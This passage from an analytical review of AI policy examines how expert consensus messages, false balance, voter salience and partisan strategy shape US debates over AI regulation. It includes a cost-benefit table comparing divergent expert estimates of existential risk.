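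Schiff and Schiff call the stories as "persuasive" as expert information, but they measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for an online seminar, which doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The 30% increase is also relative, so if 10% of the comparison group had engaged, the figure for stories would be 13%. Still, the experiment gives campaigners on either side a reason not to wait for experts to agree, since a single vivid story can lead a legislator to sign up for a seminar.

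### When experts quarrel in public

Most research on whether expert agreement changes public opinion is about climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In their theory, people first raise their estimate of how much scientists agree. This strengthens their own beliefs and worry about climate change, which then increases their support for action.

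The effect shrinks at each step. If the message raises the estimate of agreement by 12 points, and a third of each change carries over to the next step, belief rises by 4 points and support for action by little more than 1. Kahan (2017) reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* and objected that the message had no clear effect on support for action when compared directly with the control group. An effect of 1 point would be very hard to distinguish from zero, so the two sides partly disagree about whether an indirect effect counts. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues found that such messages slightly increased belief and worry but did not directly increase support for public action.

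Public disputes between experts can also hide how much experts agree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts were on each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side found it harder to tell issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they didn't, even though they had the numbers. A debate between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun could have the same effect.

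It is unclear whether any of this applies to AI risk. An honest consensus message about extinction would be hard to write, because the typical researcher in the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the risk at 5%, but more than four in ten put it at 10% or higher. Experts agree more about what to do, and it would be fair to tell the public that 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The AIMS survey's two questions about a six-month pause come closest to a test, but they presented different arguments from different people, so they can't isolate the effect of expert opinion.

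### Act early, or make it an election issue?

People who want strong rules have a good argument for moving quickly. If voters follow their party's leaders, the easiest time to pass a law with support from both parties is before those leaders have taken opposite sides. The main drawback is that early laws are often weak, because legislators agree more easily on notices and labels than on limits. Colorado's early law was strong, but it never took full effect in the two years it lasted.

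Sanders and Schneier instead recommend making AI a more salient issue, so that politicians risk losing votes if they ignore it. They wanted candidates of either party to campaign against harms from AI in the 2026 midterms. Some evidence suggests that voters were ready. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In June, only 6% of voters had put AI among their two most important issues. The two results can't show how much salience grew, because voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, and its question also covered data centres. Klaassen and colleagues say AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

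A randomised experiment by Toscano and Stone suggests that candidates of both parties can gain from some of these positions. They asked each respondent whether one stance would make them more or less likely to vote for either the Democrat or the Republican in their district. Making AI companies liable for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own side's voters. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral on limiting state regulation, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly negative. The researchers acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, though random assignment makes the comparison between stances more reliable than the totals for each stance.

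A drawback of public attention to AI risk is that one party may claim the issue. In a letter, John Hickenlooper asks the next Senate leader to create a committee on AI, partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". He also asks the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate leader, proposes mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies but wants to start with bills that already have support from both parties, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Van Hollen's approach looks more likely to produce a law in the next two years, because Democrats will need Republican votes. Hickenlooper's could succeed later if Democrats win the presidency, though the next Republican government might undo the rules.

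Opponents of strict rules can reasonably treat the poll majorities as shallow. Many people say they know little about AI, and support for caution falls in some polls when the question mentions a lead for China. A legislator might therefore not see a large majority for "regulation" as a mandate for a particular bill. This suggests that opponents should campaign on costs and details, and argue about who should make the rules rather than whether AI is dangerous.

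The technology industry already does the last of these. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

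Hayden uses almost the same count to argue that there is no patchwork of state laws. Of 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 placed specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI, and they came from 12 states. That is a good answer to anyone who cites a thousand bills, but it doesn't show that compliance is cheap, since two conflicting laws in large states could cause more trouble than thirty similar ones. Hayden also takes the laws as a sign of consensus among the American people, but legislators passed them, and most states have none of the 33.

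Relying on shallow public opinion is risky for opponents of AI rules too. Weak views can harden after a disaster or when a data centre is built nearby. Opinions that could move either way under pressure also aren't evidence that voters secretly want fewer rules.

### Whose view should count?

Some politicians say the public should decide. In Van Hollen's words, Congress must ensure that "the American people, not a small handful of tech leaders" determine how companies develop and use AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they don't trust those leaders (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). In the same poll, 91% wanted safety guardrails, but agreeing on guardrails leaves open almost every decision a legislator would have to make.

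The case for deferring to experts is strongest on questions of fact. Most voters can't judge whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model, and a majority vote wouldn't settle the question. But experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. AI researchers are also an unusual group, mostly male and highly educated, and many work for companies that AI rules would affect.

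This division of labour works only if experts can supply a usable estimate of the risk. In the 2023 exercise for people with opposing views on AI, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20% and 0.12%. Suppose a rule costs $500 per person and each life is valued at $10 million, the figure Jones uses. If we ignore the long time horizon, the benefit per person is $10 million times the risk times the share of the risk that the rule removes.

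| Share of the risk removed | Benefit if the risk is 20% | Benefit if the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $1,000,000 | $6,000 |
| One hundredth | $20,000 | $120 |

If the rule would halve the risk, it is worth $500 on either estimate, so the disagreement about the size of the risk doesn't affect the decision. If the rule would remove only 1% of the risk, the concerned group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it. Legislators could not then simply defer to "the experts", because they would have to choose between them. The calculation leaves out any harm the rule might cause, such as slower medical research.

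How the public takes part is a separate dispute. *Lost in Translation* argues that governments must make the effort to give citizens the information they need to comment. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work on AI policy at a non-profit, criticise Chuck Schumer for keeping much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023, when he was majority leader. They want the next leader to hold open hearings. Open hearings would let voters see what each company was asking for. They could also push politicians to take public sides earlier, whereas private talks make it easier to trade one provision for another.

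The Program for Public Consultation asks people for their views only after they have read the arguments on both sides, which partly answers the complaint that voters are uninformed. But this gives power to whoever writes the briefing. On AI, the writer would have to decide how to describe the chance of a catastrophe to people who have never thought about it, when experts' estimates range from 0% to 70%.
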